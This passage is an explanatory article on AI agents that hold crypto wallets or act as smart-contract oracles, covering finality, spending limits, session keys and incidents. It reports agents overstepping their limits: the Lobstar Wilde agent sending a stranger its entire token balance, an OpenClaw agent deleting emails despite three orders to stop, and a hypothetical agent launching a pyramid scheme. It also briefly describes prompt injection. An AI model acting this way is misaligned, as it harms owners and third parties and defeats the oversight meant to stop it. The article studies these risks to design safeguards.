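# Autonomous AI agents acting through smart contracts: reliability and accountability without human review

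## What smart contracts do and what changes when an AI decides

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds or moves assets according to its code. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out over several steps, using connected tools. Developers now combine the two by giving agents accounts that hold cryptocurrency and by designing contracts that pay out based on an AI model's answer. When these systems run unattended, no person approves a transaction before it executes. Payments can then respond to new information at any hour, but nobody is there to catch a wrong amount, and a blockchain seldom offers a way to recover the money.

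A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research initiative IC3, compares it to a bulletin board where people can post messages but never remove them. Computers called validators check new transactions and add them to the record in batches called blocks. Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH), is the most popular blockchain for smart contracts.

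### One payment, from signature to finality

In an example from the official Ethereum guide *Transactions*, Bob sends Alice 1 ETH. His wallet software writes a message containing Alice's address, the amount, limits on the fee and a serial number that counts the transactions from his account. It then signs the message with his account's private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can verify from the signature that the holder of the key authorised this exact message. The signature doesn't show whether that holder was Bob, a thief or a program, or why they made the payment.

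Bob also pays for the computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units. At a price of 200 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), the fee is 0.0042 ETH, so Bob's balance falls by 1.0042 ETH and Alice's rises by 1 ETH. The validator keeps 0.00021 ETH of the fee and the network destroys the rest.

The signed message goes out to the whole network and waits in a pool of pending transactions, where outsiders can usually read it. A validator includes it in a block. The other validators re-execute it, and if they get the same result, they build on that block. Alice can now see her money, but the payment has not yet reached finality, the point after which people treat a transaction as irreversible.

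An average Ethereum transaction takes about 16 minutes to become final, according to Ben Edgington, who coordinates the Ethereum Foundation's work on faster finality. Validators lock up ether as a security deposit, called their stake, and vote on which blocks are permanent. Finality takes two rounds of voting, and each round needs votes representing two-thirds of the total stake. A round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds, so the minimum is 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. An average transaction waits another half round, for a total of 960 seconds. Once a block is final, attackers who finalised a conflicting history would forfeit at least a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million ETH when Edgington wrote.

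Until then the network can in principle reorganise the most recent 63 to 95 blocks. The 16 minutes don't give Bob a chance to correct a wrong address, because a transaction that drops out in a reorganisation usually returns to the pool and enters a later block. The wait matters more to the recipient. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, runs a transfer service whose standard mode waits about 15 minutes for finality. Its fast mode waits about 20 seconds, but it charges a fee and caps the total at risk. Ethereum's developers want to cut the time to finality to around ten seconds, and a first step may come in 2027. That would help Alice, but not a payer who had sent the wrong amount.

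### Fixed rules and outside facts

Bob can also send his ETH to a contract. The official *Introduction to smart contracts* contains a complete example, a cupcake vending machine of a few dozen lines. Its purchase function takes the number of cupcakes the buyer wants, then checks that the buyer has sent at least 1 ETH per cupcake and that the machine has enough in stock. If both conditions hold, it moves the cupcakes from the machine's balance to the buyer's. If either fails, the transaction fails and the balances stay as they were. Only the account that deployed the contract can refill the stock, using a separate function.

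Each of these rules compares one number or address with another. The code has no branch for a stale cupcake, or for a price that has become far too high because ether has tripled in value. The programmer could have added a price rule, but only by foreseeing the need and deciding in advance which figure it should use. Once the contract is on the blockchain, its author generally cannot rewrite it. Allen and colleagues write that ordinary contracts of this kind enforce simple conditional rules and struggle with data analysis, finding patterns and planning.

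A smart contract also cannot look up outside information. This restriction is deliberate, because validators have to reach the same result when they re-execute a transaction. If the contract fetched a web page, two validators might receive different versions and disagree about who had been paid. Outside facts therefore have to come through an oracle, a service that delivers outside data or computation to a smart contract. A common design uses a committee of servers that fetch the data separately and combine their answers, so that a minority of dishonest servers cannot change the outcome. The committee can guarantee only that the data came from the named source, so if the source is wrong, the contract acts on the error.

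Most oracles deliver clean, structured data such as prices and sports results. The insurer AXA once sold flight-delay cover that relied on such data, because a flight's delay is a number in a database that a contract can compare with a threshold. Suppose instead that Bob has locked his 1 ETH in a contract that should pay Alice when she has repaired his roof. The evidence is a few photographs, an invoice and an exchange of messages, and conditional code cannot determine from these whether she has repaired it.

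### Three places where an AI model can enter

An AI oracle is an oracle that uses an AI model to produce its answer. In the roof contract, a model would examine the photographs and messages and return "yes" or "no", and the contract's fixed rule would pay Alice if the answer was "yes". The model has no access to the money, but its answer determines where it goes. Allen and colleagues imagine insurance contracts that use claimants' narratives, police reports and repair shops' inspection reports. They also point to prediction markets, where people bet on events and human proposers now supply many of the answers. In one study they cite, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, resolved 89.3% of 1,660 prediction markets correctly, though accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question.

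An AI model can also set the parameters of a contract whose rules stay the same. Lending platforms are the main case. If Bob borrows his 1 ETH from a lending contract, he leaves other tokens as collateral, and the contract charges him interest. If the collateral's value falls below a set limit relative to the debt, the contract lets outsiders repay the loan and take the collateral. This is called liquidation. The interest rate and the collateral limit are stored numbers, and on many platforms the community votes to change them.

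*From Rules to Rewards* (2025) describes a system called Auto.gov that replaces the vote with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the highest score. The program observes collateral levels, demand for loans, market volatility and the risk of liquidations. It can adjust borrowing rates, liquidation thresholds and the share of income that the platform keeps in reserve. Its score at each step is

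reward = −|U − U*| + λ × (platform revenue) − γ × (liquidation penalty)

where U is the fraction of deposits currently out on loan, U* is the target for that fraction, and λ and γ are weights that the designers choose. The weights matter a good deal to borrowers. With a small γ, the program can earn a high score while liquidating many of them.

A change to a parameter affects every account that depends on it, as happened on 10 March 2026 at Aave, a large lending platform. According to Rekt's *Aave*, a risk engine run by the firm Chaos Labs computed a new value that morning for the formula Aave used to price wstETH, a token backed by staked ether. An automated layer executed the update one block later, with no manual review. Aave's contracts then valued the token at about 1.19 ETH when the market ratio was about 1.23. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, by another of Aave's risk advisers, reports that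 the update pushed the price down by roughly 2.85% and set off some $26.6 million of liquidations. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that the losses fell on 34 accounts and that the cause was a mismatch between a stored ratio and its timestamp.

None of these accounts describes the risk engine as a language model, so the case is not evidence of how often AI models err. It does show how a wrong parameter causes damage, which would happen the same way whatever had computed the parameter. In its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update and pointed to thousands of earlier ones that had gone through safely, a record consistent with a system that fails rarely but expensively.

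An agent has the widest role when it sends transactions itself. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, list several toolkits for this. AgentKit, from the exchange Coinbase, gives an agent tools to manage a wallet and deploy contracts, and ElizaOS lets people with little technical knowledge create agents that trade or issue tokens. Bob becomes the owner, the person whose assets the agent handles, and his instructions and settings form its mandate. He might write, "Pay Alice when the roof is done, if the bill looks fair." The agent then chooses when to pay, how much, and to which address.

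Validators process an AI agent's transaction exactly as they would a human user's. The Ethereum guide still describes an ordinary user account as one "managed by a human", but the network verifies the signature and has no test for whether a human manages the account. Any limit on what the agent may do has to come from elsewhere, such as a smart-contract wallet, an account governed by code that can restrict its signer.

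### Why the model runs off the blockchain

In all three roles, the model normally runs on an ordinary server, and only its result reaches the blockchain. The most obvious reason is cost, because every validator repeats every computation. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that running a model on the blockchain can cost several orders of magnitude more than running it in the cloud. Size is also an obstacle, since a single Ethereum contract can hold at most 24 kilobytes, while a small language model with eight billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up eight gigabytes.

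Smart contracts must also be deterministic, but language models usually sample each word from a range of likely ones. Two validators running the same model on the same question could therefore get different answers and fail to agree on the block. An agent also needs to search the web and call other services, which a contract cannot do.

When the model runs on a server, there has to be a way to check that the server ran the right model. Engineers have three main ways to address this. The operator can put down a deposit, which it loses if a challenger shows that the result was false. The model can run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that signs a statement of what code it ran. Or the operator can attach a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that the computation was correct. These methods add very different amounts of computing time. A trusted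 execution environment slowed an eight-billion-parameter model by less than 7% in one measurement, whereas zero-knowledge proofs took on the order of a minute for networks with only about 18 million parameters.

Even a perfect proof of the computation shows only that a particular model returned "yes" when given Alice's photographs, not that the roof is watertight.

### Variable decisions and fixed execution

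The central difficulty arises when the model's output becomes a transaction. Language models, which work by statistical inference, handle ambiguity well but sometimes produce confident falsehoods or give different answers to the same question. The blockchain carries out the instruction it receives, identically on every machine. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) compares a contract's inputs, which are transactions and the state of the blockchain, with an agent's, which include prompts, web services, market data, stored memories and the claims of the parties it deals with. A contract that enforces a spending limit cannot determine whether a malicious web page has manipulated the agent that is spending.

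Gong cites a proposal called EigenAI that would make a model's output exactly repeatable, so that others could re-run the model and dispute a false report of its output. Repeatability would make the model's mistakes easier to investigate but would not prevent them, and a smart contract would still transfer money based on a wrong output.

In February 2026, an AI agent sent a stranger about $450,000 worth of tokens instead of about $300 worth, with no attacker involved and no unlucky sampling that the owner could identify. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer pashpashpash, describes the agent, which had its own wallet and ran on a system called OpenClaw. It regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of a token and gave it to strangers who begged for money online. One morning its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The developer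 started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it reconstructed the habit, but not the fact that its wallet already held 52 million of the tokens, a gift from the token's creator. When a stranger asked for about $320, the agent bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook the entire balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

The signature was valid, the tokens existed and the recipient's address was the intended one, so there was no basis for the blockchain to reject the transfer. A person who glanced at "52,000,000 tokens" before approving the gift would probably have stopped. However, the developer's account is a single case and does not show how often such errors occur.

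Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, sets out why a mistake of this sort matters more here than in most software, by comparing a request to a web service with a blockchain transaction:

| | Web request (for example, to a weather service) | Blockchain transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Main action | Retrieves information | Signs and sends a change to the record |
| Reversal | Reversible, or harmless to repeat | Irreversible and final |
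| Cost of an error | Low, such as a wrong forecast | High, such as a permanent financial loss |
| Surroundings | Cooperative | Adversarial by default |
| Authority | An access key with limited scope | A private key, whose holder has full control |
| Consistency of the record | One operator's copy, which may lag | Many copies, which anyone can verify |

Because pending transactions are publicly visible, other traders can act on them before they execute. If Bob's agent is about to buy a large amount of a token, a trader can buy first, let the agent's purchase push the price up, and sell right after at the agent's expense. This is called a sandwich attack, and it breaks none of the network's rules. A plain transfer to Alice can't be exploited this way, so the danger grows with the complexity of what the agent does.

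As the row on authority shows, losing an ordinary private key is serious because whoever holds it can move everything in the account. By contrast, a company can issue a web service key that only reads data, and can cancel it the same day.

A bank payment is a fairer comparison than a request to a weather service. Many web requests move money or delete files, and an agent can do lasting harm through those too. As Marino and Juels point out, banks can often reverse a payment sent to the wrong recipient, and they can freeze an account or halt a transfer in progress. Public blockchains deliberately lack an institution with these powers, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze those tokens. Compared with a bank payment, a blockchain transaction is distinctive because it has no intermediary and relies on an all-or-nothing key.

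### Two meanings of "autonomous"

People call both AI agents and smart contracts "autonomous", and Allen and colleagues argue that marketing for agent wallets confuses two senses of the word. In AI research, an autonomous system is one that acts on its own perception and learning instead of following a script, which they call intelligence autonomy. In writing about blockchains, an autonomous program is one that resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, which they call execution autonomy.

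The cupcake machine has execution autonomy but no intelligence. Bob's agent can decide for itself whether Alice's bill is fair, but it lacks execution autonomy because Bob, or the company hosting the model, can switch off the server at any time. Giving the agent a wallet changes neither fact. The wallet automates payment, so the agent can pay without waiting for approval. Some conventional payment companies already offer this.

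The distinction matters because switching off an agent does not undo what it has already done. A signed payment still stands once it is in a block, and a contract that the agent deployed keeps running under its own code. Marino and Juels give the example of an owner who tells an agent to increase their cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent decides to launch a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which would keep taking money from victims after the agent had stopped.

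Some developers want agents to have both kinds of autonomy. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain project Oasis that lets developers run agents inside trusted execution environments on a decentralised network. For those agents, someone has to check the assumption that the operator can always shut them down.

### What adaptation gains and which checks disappear

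The main reasons to let an AI decide are that it is fast, works around the clock and can use evidence that ordinary contracts cannot read. An agent can monitor prices, wallet movements and social media and act on them faster than a person could. An AI oracle could settle a question in minutes, while the existing human process is slow. The oracle service UMA, for example, gives anyone 48 hours to challenge a proposed answer before it becomes binding.

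Small purchases may be the strongest case for letting agents act without human review. Gong observes that an agent that needs a single data request or one answer from another model cannot wait while its owner opens a supplier account and approves an invoice. The review can easily cost more than the purchase.

These are still mostly expected gains. Allen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, say that its advocates have tended to show that agents can make payments on blockchains, and still need to measure the benefit against centralised alternatives. A fair comparison would also subtract the losses that a person would have prevented.

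Those losses depend on which person the AI replaces. An AI oracle may replace the proposer who looked up the answer or the challenger who disputed it. An automated parameter setter replaces the community that discussed a new collateral limit before voting on it, slowly enough for someone to spot a bad number. An agent that makes payments replaces the owner who would have signed each one, and who knows roughly what a roof repair costs and remembers paying Alice last week.

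The data in a transaction is a string of hexadecimal characters that almost nobody can read, so people have often signed without knowing what they were approving. A newer standard, Clear Signing, has the wallet translate the data into a sentence, such as "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH", before the user signs. This protects users only if they read the sentence and compare it with what they meant to do. When an AI agent signs without human review, other software has to make that comparison, and someone has to have written down beforehand what the owner meant.

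## Deciding how much authority to give the agent

An owner who connects an agent to a wallet has to choose what it can do without asking. Bob could let his agent only read Alice's invoice, or he could give it full control of his wallet by handing over the private key. Algithami reviewed 317 works on agents and blockchains and sorted the possible arrangements into five patterns, which differ in who holds the key, who can stop a transaction and how much a failure can cost.

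| Pattern | Who holds the key | Who or what can stop a transaction | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | The owner | The owner, who makes every transaction | Nothing directly, but the owner may act on a false report |
| Simulation and proposal | The owner | The owner, by refusing to sign | Whatever the owner signs by mistake |
| Delegated execution | The owner has the main key and the agent has a limited one | The wallet's code, or the owner by cancelling the agent's key | The most that the limits allow before the owner cancels the key |
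| Autonomous signing | A signing service or secure hardware, which signs at the agent's request | The service's checks, or an operator who switches signing off | Everything in the account, if the checks fail |
| Several agents together | A contract that acts once enough agents have voted for a proposal | Any group of agents large enough to block the vote | Everything the contract controls, if enough agents collude or share an error |

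A read-only agent uses blockchain records and web pages to answer questions such as whether a lending platform looks safe. It cannot move money, but an attacker who feeds it false data may lead its owner into a bad trade. The attacker may also try to change the agent's behavior by planting text in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Algithami recommends that such agents query several independent sources and report any conflict between them instead of averaging the results.

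An agent that makes proposals also drafts the transaction. If Bob asks it to earn interest on 10,000 USDC at low risk, it finds candidate platforms, gets quotes, tries each plan on a copy of the blockchain's current state, and scores the results by yield, fees and safety. Bob then previews the best few and signs one or none. Coinbase released a tool of this type on 9 November 2026. According to Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026), AI assistants can use it to prepare trades and payments, but the user has to approve them manually.

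Delegated execution is the first arrangement in which the agent runs unattended, and the wallet's own code on the blockchain enforces the agent's limits. With autonomous signing, the agent also runs unattended, but the policy checks mostly run in a service off the blockchain. These checks use ordinary code to test whether a proposed transaction obeys set limits. The service can also simulate a transaction before signing it, or refuse one that looks unlike the agent's past behaviour, which would be expensive or impractical in a smart contract, but the owner has to trust the service. Algithami considers correlated failure the most dangerous case, for example when one stolen credential gives access to the agent, the policy checks and the signer together.

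When several agents work together, one usually proposes a transaction, others assess the risk and vote, and a simple executor carries out whatever passes. Algithami ranks this arrangement highest in authority and risk, although the vote leaves each agent with less power than a single autonomous signer has. How much safety it adds depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. If each verifier misses a tenth of bad proposals, two verifiers with independent errors will both miss only a hundredth, but two copies of the same model reading the same false web page could still both miss a tenth.

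For applications that manage significant sums, Algithami advises starting with proposals or delegated execution and extending the agent's authority as experience accumulates.

### How a wallet enforces limits

A standard named ERC-4337 sets out a common way for smart-contract wallets to enforce limits on their signers. Suppose Bob wants his agent to buy small amounts of building material. His software generates a second key for the agent, known as a session key, and registers it with the wallet together with its limits and an expiry date. A payment then runs as follows:

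1. The agent writes a request that names the wallet, the payment and the maximum fee, and signs it with the session key.
2. A server known as a bundler packs this request and others into one ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract, EntryPoint.
3. EntryPoint calls the validation function in Bob's wallet, which checks the signature and tests the payment against the session key's limits.
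4. If the payment passes, the wallet makes it. If it fails, the money stays where it is.

If the agent goes wrong or someone steals the session key, Bob can cancel that key without moving his funds to a new address. The agent also doesn't need to hold ether for fees, because a separate contract called a paymaster can pay them under its own rules. However, Algithami warns that badly designed validation code can leave an agent with nearly the same broad power as an ordinary private key.

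ERC-4337 requires an account that runs on code. EIP-7702, which Ethereum adopted in its Pectra upgrade of May 2025, lets Bob add code to the account he already has. He signs an authorisation that points his address to a contract, and the account can then apply session keys and caps. His original key still has full control and can bypass every limit, so he must not give that key to the agent. Thieves can now also trick people into authorising malicious code, which can empty the account. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) lists exploits involving EIP-7702 separately in its review of the previous year's security problems.

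Signing services for autonomous agents often use threshold signing, which also works on blockchains without programmable accounts. The key exists only as shares on separate machines, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce a normal signature. If the agent's server, a policy service and Bob's phone each hold one share, and any two can sign, a thief who steals only the agent's share cannot move money. But the agent and the phone can together sign a payment that the policy service would have rejected. Requiring the policy service's share for every signature prevents this, but then nobody can make payments while the service is offline. Alternatively, a trusted execution environment can hold the whole key and sign only what passes its checks.

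### What each limit stops

A cap per transaction limits the loss from a single mistake, and a cap per period limits the total loss from a series of them. With a $100 cap per transaction and no daily limit, a malfunctioning agent or a thief with its session key could still empty a $250,000 wallet in 2,500 payments. If the wallet also has a cap of $500 a day and the key expires after a week, either could take at most about $3,500.

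An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted recipients, contracts or functions. A list that names only contracts can leave a serious gap, because token contracts generally have an "approve" function, which gives another address the right to withdraw tokens later. If Bob lets his agent call the USDC contract without restricting the functions, the agent can approve a stranger to withdraw his entire balance, and a cap on outgoing transfers won't count the approval. Algithami therefore favours rules that test a transaction's effects, including any approvals it grants, as well as its destination. Some systems check such limits with a solver, a program that tests logical conditions.

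The owner can also give an agent an operator role, which lets it trade the assets in an account but not withdraw them, as the trading experiment DX Terminal Pro did. This prevents the agent from sending the money away, but a trade can also move value out. An attacker could create a worthless token and get the agent to spend all the account's ether on it. An operator role therefore also needs a list of permitted tokens and a limit on price.

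A delay makes a large payment wait, perhaps for a day, so that the owner can cancel it. It helps only if somebody is watching, and it is useless for a trade whose price will change within minutes. A threshold for human approval requires the owner to approve payments above a certain amount and lets the rest through. It also needs a cap on total spending per period, because otherwise an agent can spend $1,000 in ten payments of $100 without reaching the threshold. An emergency pause, which freezes an account after something has gone wrong, supplements these limits.

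### Wallets sold for agents

Commercial products now include several of these limits. Coinbase introduced Agentic Wallets in February 2026. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*, they keep private keys in trusted execution environments, apart from the language model's prompts, offer caps per session and per transaction, and block transactions that a screening system rates as high-risk. In PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the company calls the underlying payment protocol, x402, "battle-tested" after more than 50 million transactions. An error rate would be more informative than this figure, which only measures use.

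Coinbase for Agents, a separate product launched in June 2026, lets AI agents trade through a customer's account. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that the company announced new limits for it on 11 November. Customers can now cap the size of each trade and the total volume over 24 hours. They can also set an "auto-stop", which halts trading when the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. Because the auto-stop acts only after the loss, it would not prevent a single disastrous trade. An ordinary fall in the market could also trigger it.

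These limits run on Coinbase's servers, and only the logged-in customer can change them, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, so an agent cannot raise its own cap, whatever it has read or forgotten. When the limits came out, Coinbase had not yet launched a further control that would let customers allow shares but forbid derivatives.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is much weaker than one enforced outside the agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Summer Yue, who told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started clearing old emails and continued despite three orders to stop. If the email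 system had required Yue to confirm each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after the instruction was lost.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave a stranger its entire balance of a token in February 2026, was developed by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who publishes as pashpashpash. For weeks Pash let the agent read and write but kept it away from money and other people. Then he got bored, and on 20 February he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the aim was to reach $1 million and that he told the agent to make no mistakes. Pash wrote that developers should shape an agent's motivations and personality instead of telling it what not to do.

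Strangers then created a token named LOBSTAR after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The gift's market value was soon several times Pash's deposit. The amount at risk had grown without any decision by the owner, while the agent's authority stayed the same.

A user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. According to ChainCatcher, the agent sent him 52,439,283 tokens instead of about $300 worth.

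Accounts of the loss differ widely. Pash put it at roughly $450,000, while SolanaFloor and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) give $441,000. The agent's post, which COIN360 quotes, called it "a quarter million dollars", and ForkLog uses that figure. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. After the publicity pushed up the price, the same tokens had a market value of almost $550,000. The higher estimates multiply the number of tokens by a market price that nobody could have obtained for all of them at once. The $40,000 is closer to what Pash would have received from a quick sale that day.

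Pash blamed the session crash. The agent had never written its balance to a file, and after the crash it mistook the whole balance for its latest purchase. OpenClaw prompts an agent to save important facts before compressing a long conversation, but not before a crash.

ChainCatcher and COIN360 report a rival theory that the agent made a mistake with units. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of very small units, and software has to put the decimal point in the right place. According to this theory, the agent intended to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. However, COIN360 also reports that the transfer emptied the balance. Pash's explanation accounts for this, whereas a misplaced decimal point would match the full balance only by coincidence. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The agent's wallet reportedly climbed above $300,000 afterwards, partly from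 fees on the extra trading, but that doesn't establish that anyone planned the transfer.

Nothing limited the size of the agent's transfers. The agent habitually gave money to strangers, so a cap on each transfer would have suited it, but an allowlist of recipients would not. The cap should have been set in tokens, because a dollar cap depends on a price, and the price of a new token can be badly wrong. At Pash's valuation, $300 was about 35,000 tokens. A cap of 100,000 tokens would have left room for price changes and kept the loss below $900. Solana's standard token program already lets an owner authorise someone else to spend a fixed number of tokens. Pash could also have moved the gift to a wallet that the agent could not access.

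In the same month another agent, Owockibot, leaked its private key. A cap in the agent's own software doesn't protect against this, because a thief can sign with different software. Limits in a smart-contract wallet would still restrict a thief who had only a session key.

### What a cap is worth

An invented example gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose an agent makes 200 small transfers a month from a wallet holding $250,000, and each transfer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending everything. The chance of at least one such error in a month is

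1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.181

and the expected loss is 0.181 × $250,000, or about $45,000. Most months would pass without any loss, and roughly one in five or six would end with an empty wallet.

Now suppose the wallet caps each transfer at $100, so it rejects any attempt to send the whole balance. Assume pessimistically that every error sends the full $100 to the wrong person. The expected monthly loss is then 200 × 0.001 × $100 = $20.

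These figures assume that errors are independent, that the wallet starts each month full, that the intended payments barely reduce the balance, and that nobody returns the money. The cap must also cover every way of moving assets, including approvals. The error rate was not measured, but the case for a cap doesn't depend on its exact value. The cap costs almost nothing, and even at 1 error in 100,000 transfers, the expected loss without it would be about $500 a month.

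The weakest assumption is that the agent's errors are independent. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may repeat the same mistake in every payment, and a month of 200 wrong payments of $100 comes to $20,000. If correct payments average $10, 200 of them total $2,000, so a monthly cap of $3,000 would prevent most of that loss without blocking correct payments.

### Whether agents have earned more authority

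Owners have a stronger reason to set loose limits for trading, since an agent with a $100 cap can't do much with a large portfolio. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined how investment agents have used such authority in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. They classified 1,035 of about 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects as trading or investment agents and studied ten closely. They chose the ten for size and variety, not as a statistical sample.

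Only three of the ten traded with pooled funds. Even when an agent's wallet was public, the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had initiated its trades. Core contributors to ElizaOS told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team at Virtuals Protocol, where people had launched more than 17,000 agents, said most were basic connections to other services.

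Yu and colleagues analysed 11 projects on Solana, each with a treasury (a pool of assets that the project invested) and a token that the public could buy. They used daily balances and prices, matched each sale with the earliest remaining purchase, and valued unsold tokens at the market price. At the latest count, the treasuries had gained a total of $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. The median wallet made nothing or lost money in every project, and the top 1% of profitable wallets made 81.4% of all gains. The tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL's largest fall over the study period was 54%.

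These results are a strong warning against buying such tokens, but they show little about how well an agent trades. A buyer's profit depended on when they bought and sold the project's own token, and its price followed enthusiasm for AI agents more closely than it followed the treasury. One project, Aiccelerate DAO, also dominates the total. Its 9,982 wallets lost a mean of $16,614 each, or about $166 million altogether, even though its treasury made a profit.

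The treasury gains are weak evidence that agents can manage money unattended. The method cannot distinguish tokens a treasury bought from tokens it was given, and a person may have chosen the trades. The study also does not prove that the agents' decisions lost money.

Tests with fixed tasks come closer to measuring the models themselves. The CAIA benchmark, published in October 2025, tested 17 models on 178 tasks of the kind that junior crypto analysts handle. Without tools, even the leading models scored about 28%. With tools, the best score was 67.4%, compared with 80% for people. The models often relied on web search when better blockchain data was available. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

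Yu and colleagues also cite three trading tests from late 2025. In the first, most agents failed to beat a strategy of buying and holding shares from the Dow Jones index over four months. In the second, which covered American and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, general intelligence did not translate into trading ability. In the third, tools, memory and the way agents worked together affected profits more than the choice of model. Beating the market is a harsh standard, which most professional fund managers also fail to meet, and it has little bearing on whether an agent can pay an invoice correctly.

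An agent that makes payments needs consistency more than brilliance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Given several chances, the same five models could solve every group, which suggests that they had the ability but did not apply it reliably.

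The test probably overstates how often a model would fail on ordinary questions, because its designers built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. It also tests models on single questions, not as agents with tools. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for a model judging photographs of Alice's roof than for one copying an amount from her invoice.

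Even at a low failure rate, failures add up over many transactions. If an agent failed independently on 3% of its payments, it would have about a 0.2% chance of completing 200 payments without a failure. If it failed on 0.1%, the chance would be about 82%.

### What human approval costs and what it catches

The value of that check depends on what the agent could otherwise lose. In the $250,000 wallet example, each uncapped transfer carries an expected loss of $250, so a one-minute review by the owner is worthwhile even if it catches only half of the errors. With a $100 cap, the expected loss falls to ten cents. Reviewing all 200 transfers at a minute each would take more than three hours a month to save at most $20. A better arrangement is to let the wallet handle routine payments under a cap and get the owner's approval for larger ones.

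Reviewing every transfer also makes each review less reliable. At one error per thousand transfers, the owner in the example would approve about five months of correct payments between errors, and would have little reason to keep reading carefully. Algithami describes the owner's understanding as the last gate and expects it to fail most when previews are long or technical, or when the owner has to decide quickly in a volatile market.

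Adding human approvers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenZeppelin's review includes the February 2025 theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign the transaction, but the thieves had tampered with the website that displayed it. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer and unknowingly authorised a different transaction.

Delay can also cause losses. If the value of Bob's collateral falls at three in the morning, an agent could repay part of his loan immediately, whereas waiting for his approval could lead to liquidation. Algithami also notes that approving every transaction limits how complex a strategy can be and makes repetitive, low-risk work tedious.

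Consumers appear more comfortable letting an AI agent advise them than act for them. In research that PYMNTS reports, 63% would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it fill out and submit an application. For an owner, the kind of action can matter as much as whether the agent acts at all. Repaying Bob's loan can only reduce his debt, while a payment to an unfamiliar address may be impossible to recover. He could therefore let the agent repay the loan at any hour and pay Alice up to $100 per payment, but require his signature before it pays anyone new.

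## Using AI judgements as inputs to a contract

An AI oracle has no wallet whose spending an owner could limit, so a safeguard has to catch a wrong answer before the contract acts on it.

### One question from request to payment

Suppose a contract holds $10,000 in bets on whether the actor Glen Powell will host an episode of the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, put this question to three language models, as one of 1,189 from the prediction exchange Kalshi. No money depended on the test, but a contract could handle the question as follows:

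1. After the deadline, the contract sends the oracle the question and the rule for settling it.
2. The oracle's software searches for evidence. Kota's system collected up to ten articles per question, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date.
3. The model reads the articles and returns "yes" or "no", a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons. All three models answered "no", because none of the ten articles named Powell as a host.
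4. The oracle posts the answer on the blockchain with a deposit, known as a bond. UMA, which settles questions for the prediction platform Polymarket, lets anyone post an answer this way.
5. A challenge period runs, usually between two hours and two days at UMA. If someone disputes the answer, holders of UMA's token vote on it, which takes another 48 to 96 hours.
6. If nobody objects, the contract pays everyone who bet on "no".

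Powell did host an episode, but the articles given to the models either predated the announcement or didn't mention him. The models' answers were reasonable given those articles, but the contract would have paid the wrong people unless a challenger had noticed the error.

An insurance claim could go through the same steps. If a storm damages Bob's roof, he submits photographs, a repair invoice and a weather report, and a model decides whether the storm caused the damage. The challenge period offers less protection here because only Bob and his insurer have money at stake, whereas a popular market may have thousands of traders watching, with money on both sides. Bob also supplies most of the evidence and stands to gain from the claim. A challenger would need to see that evidence, and Bob may not want to publish photographs of his home.

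### How often the answers are right

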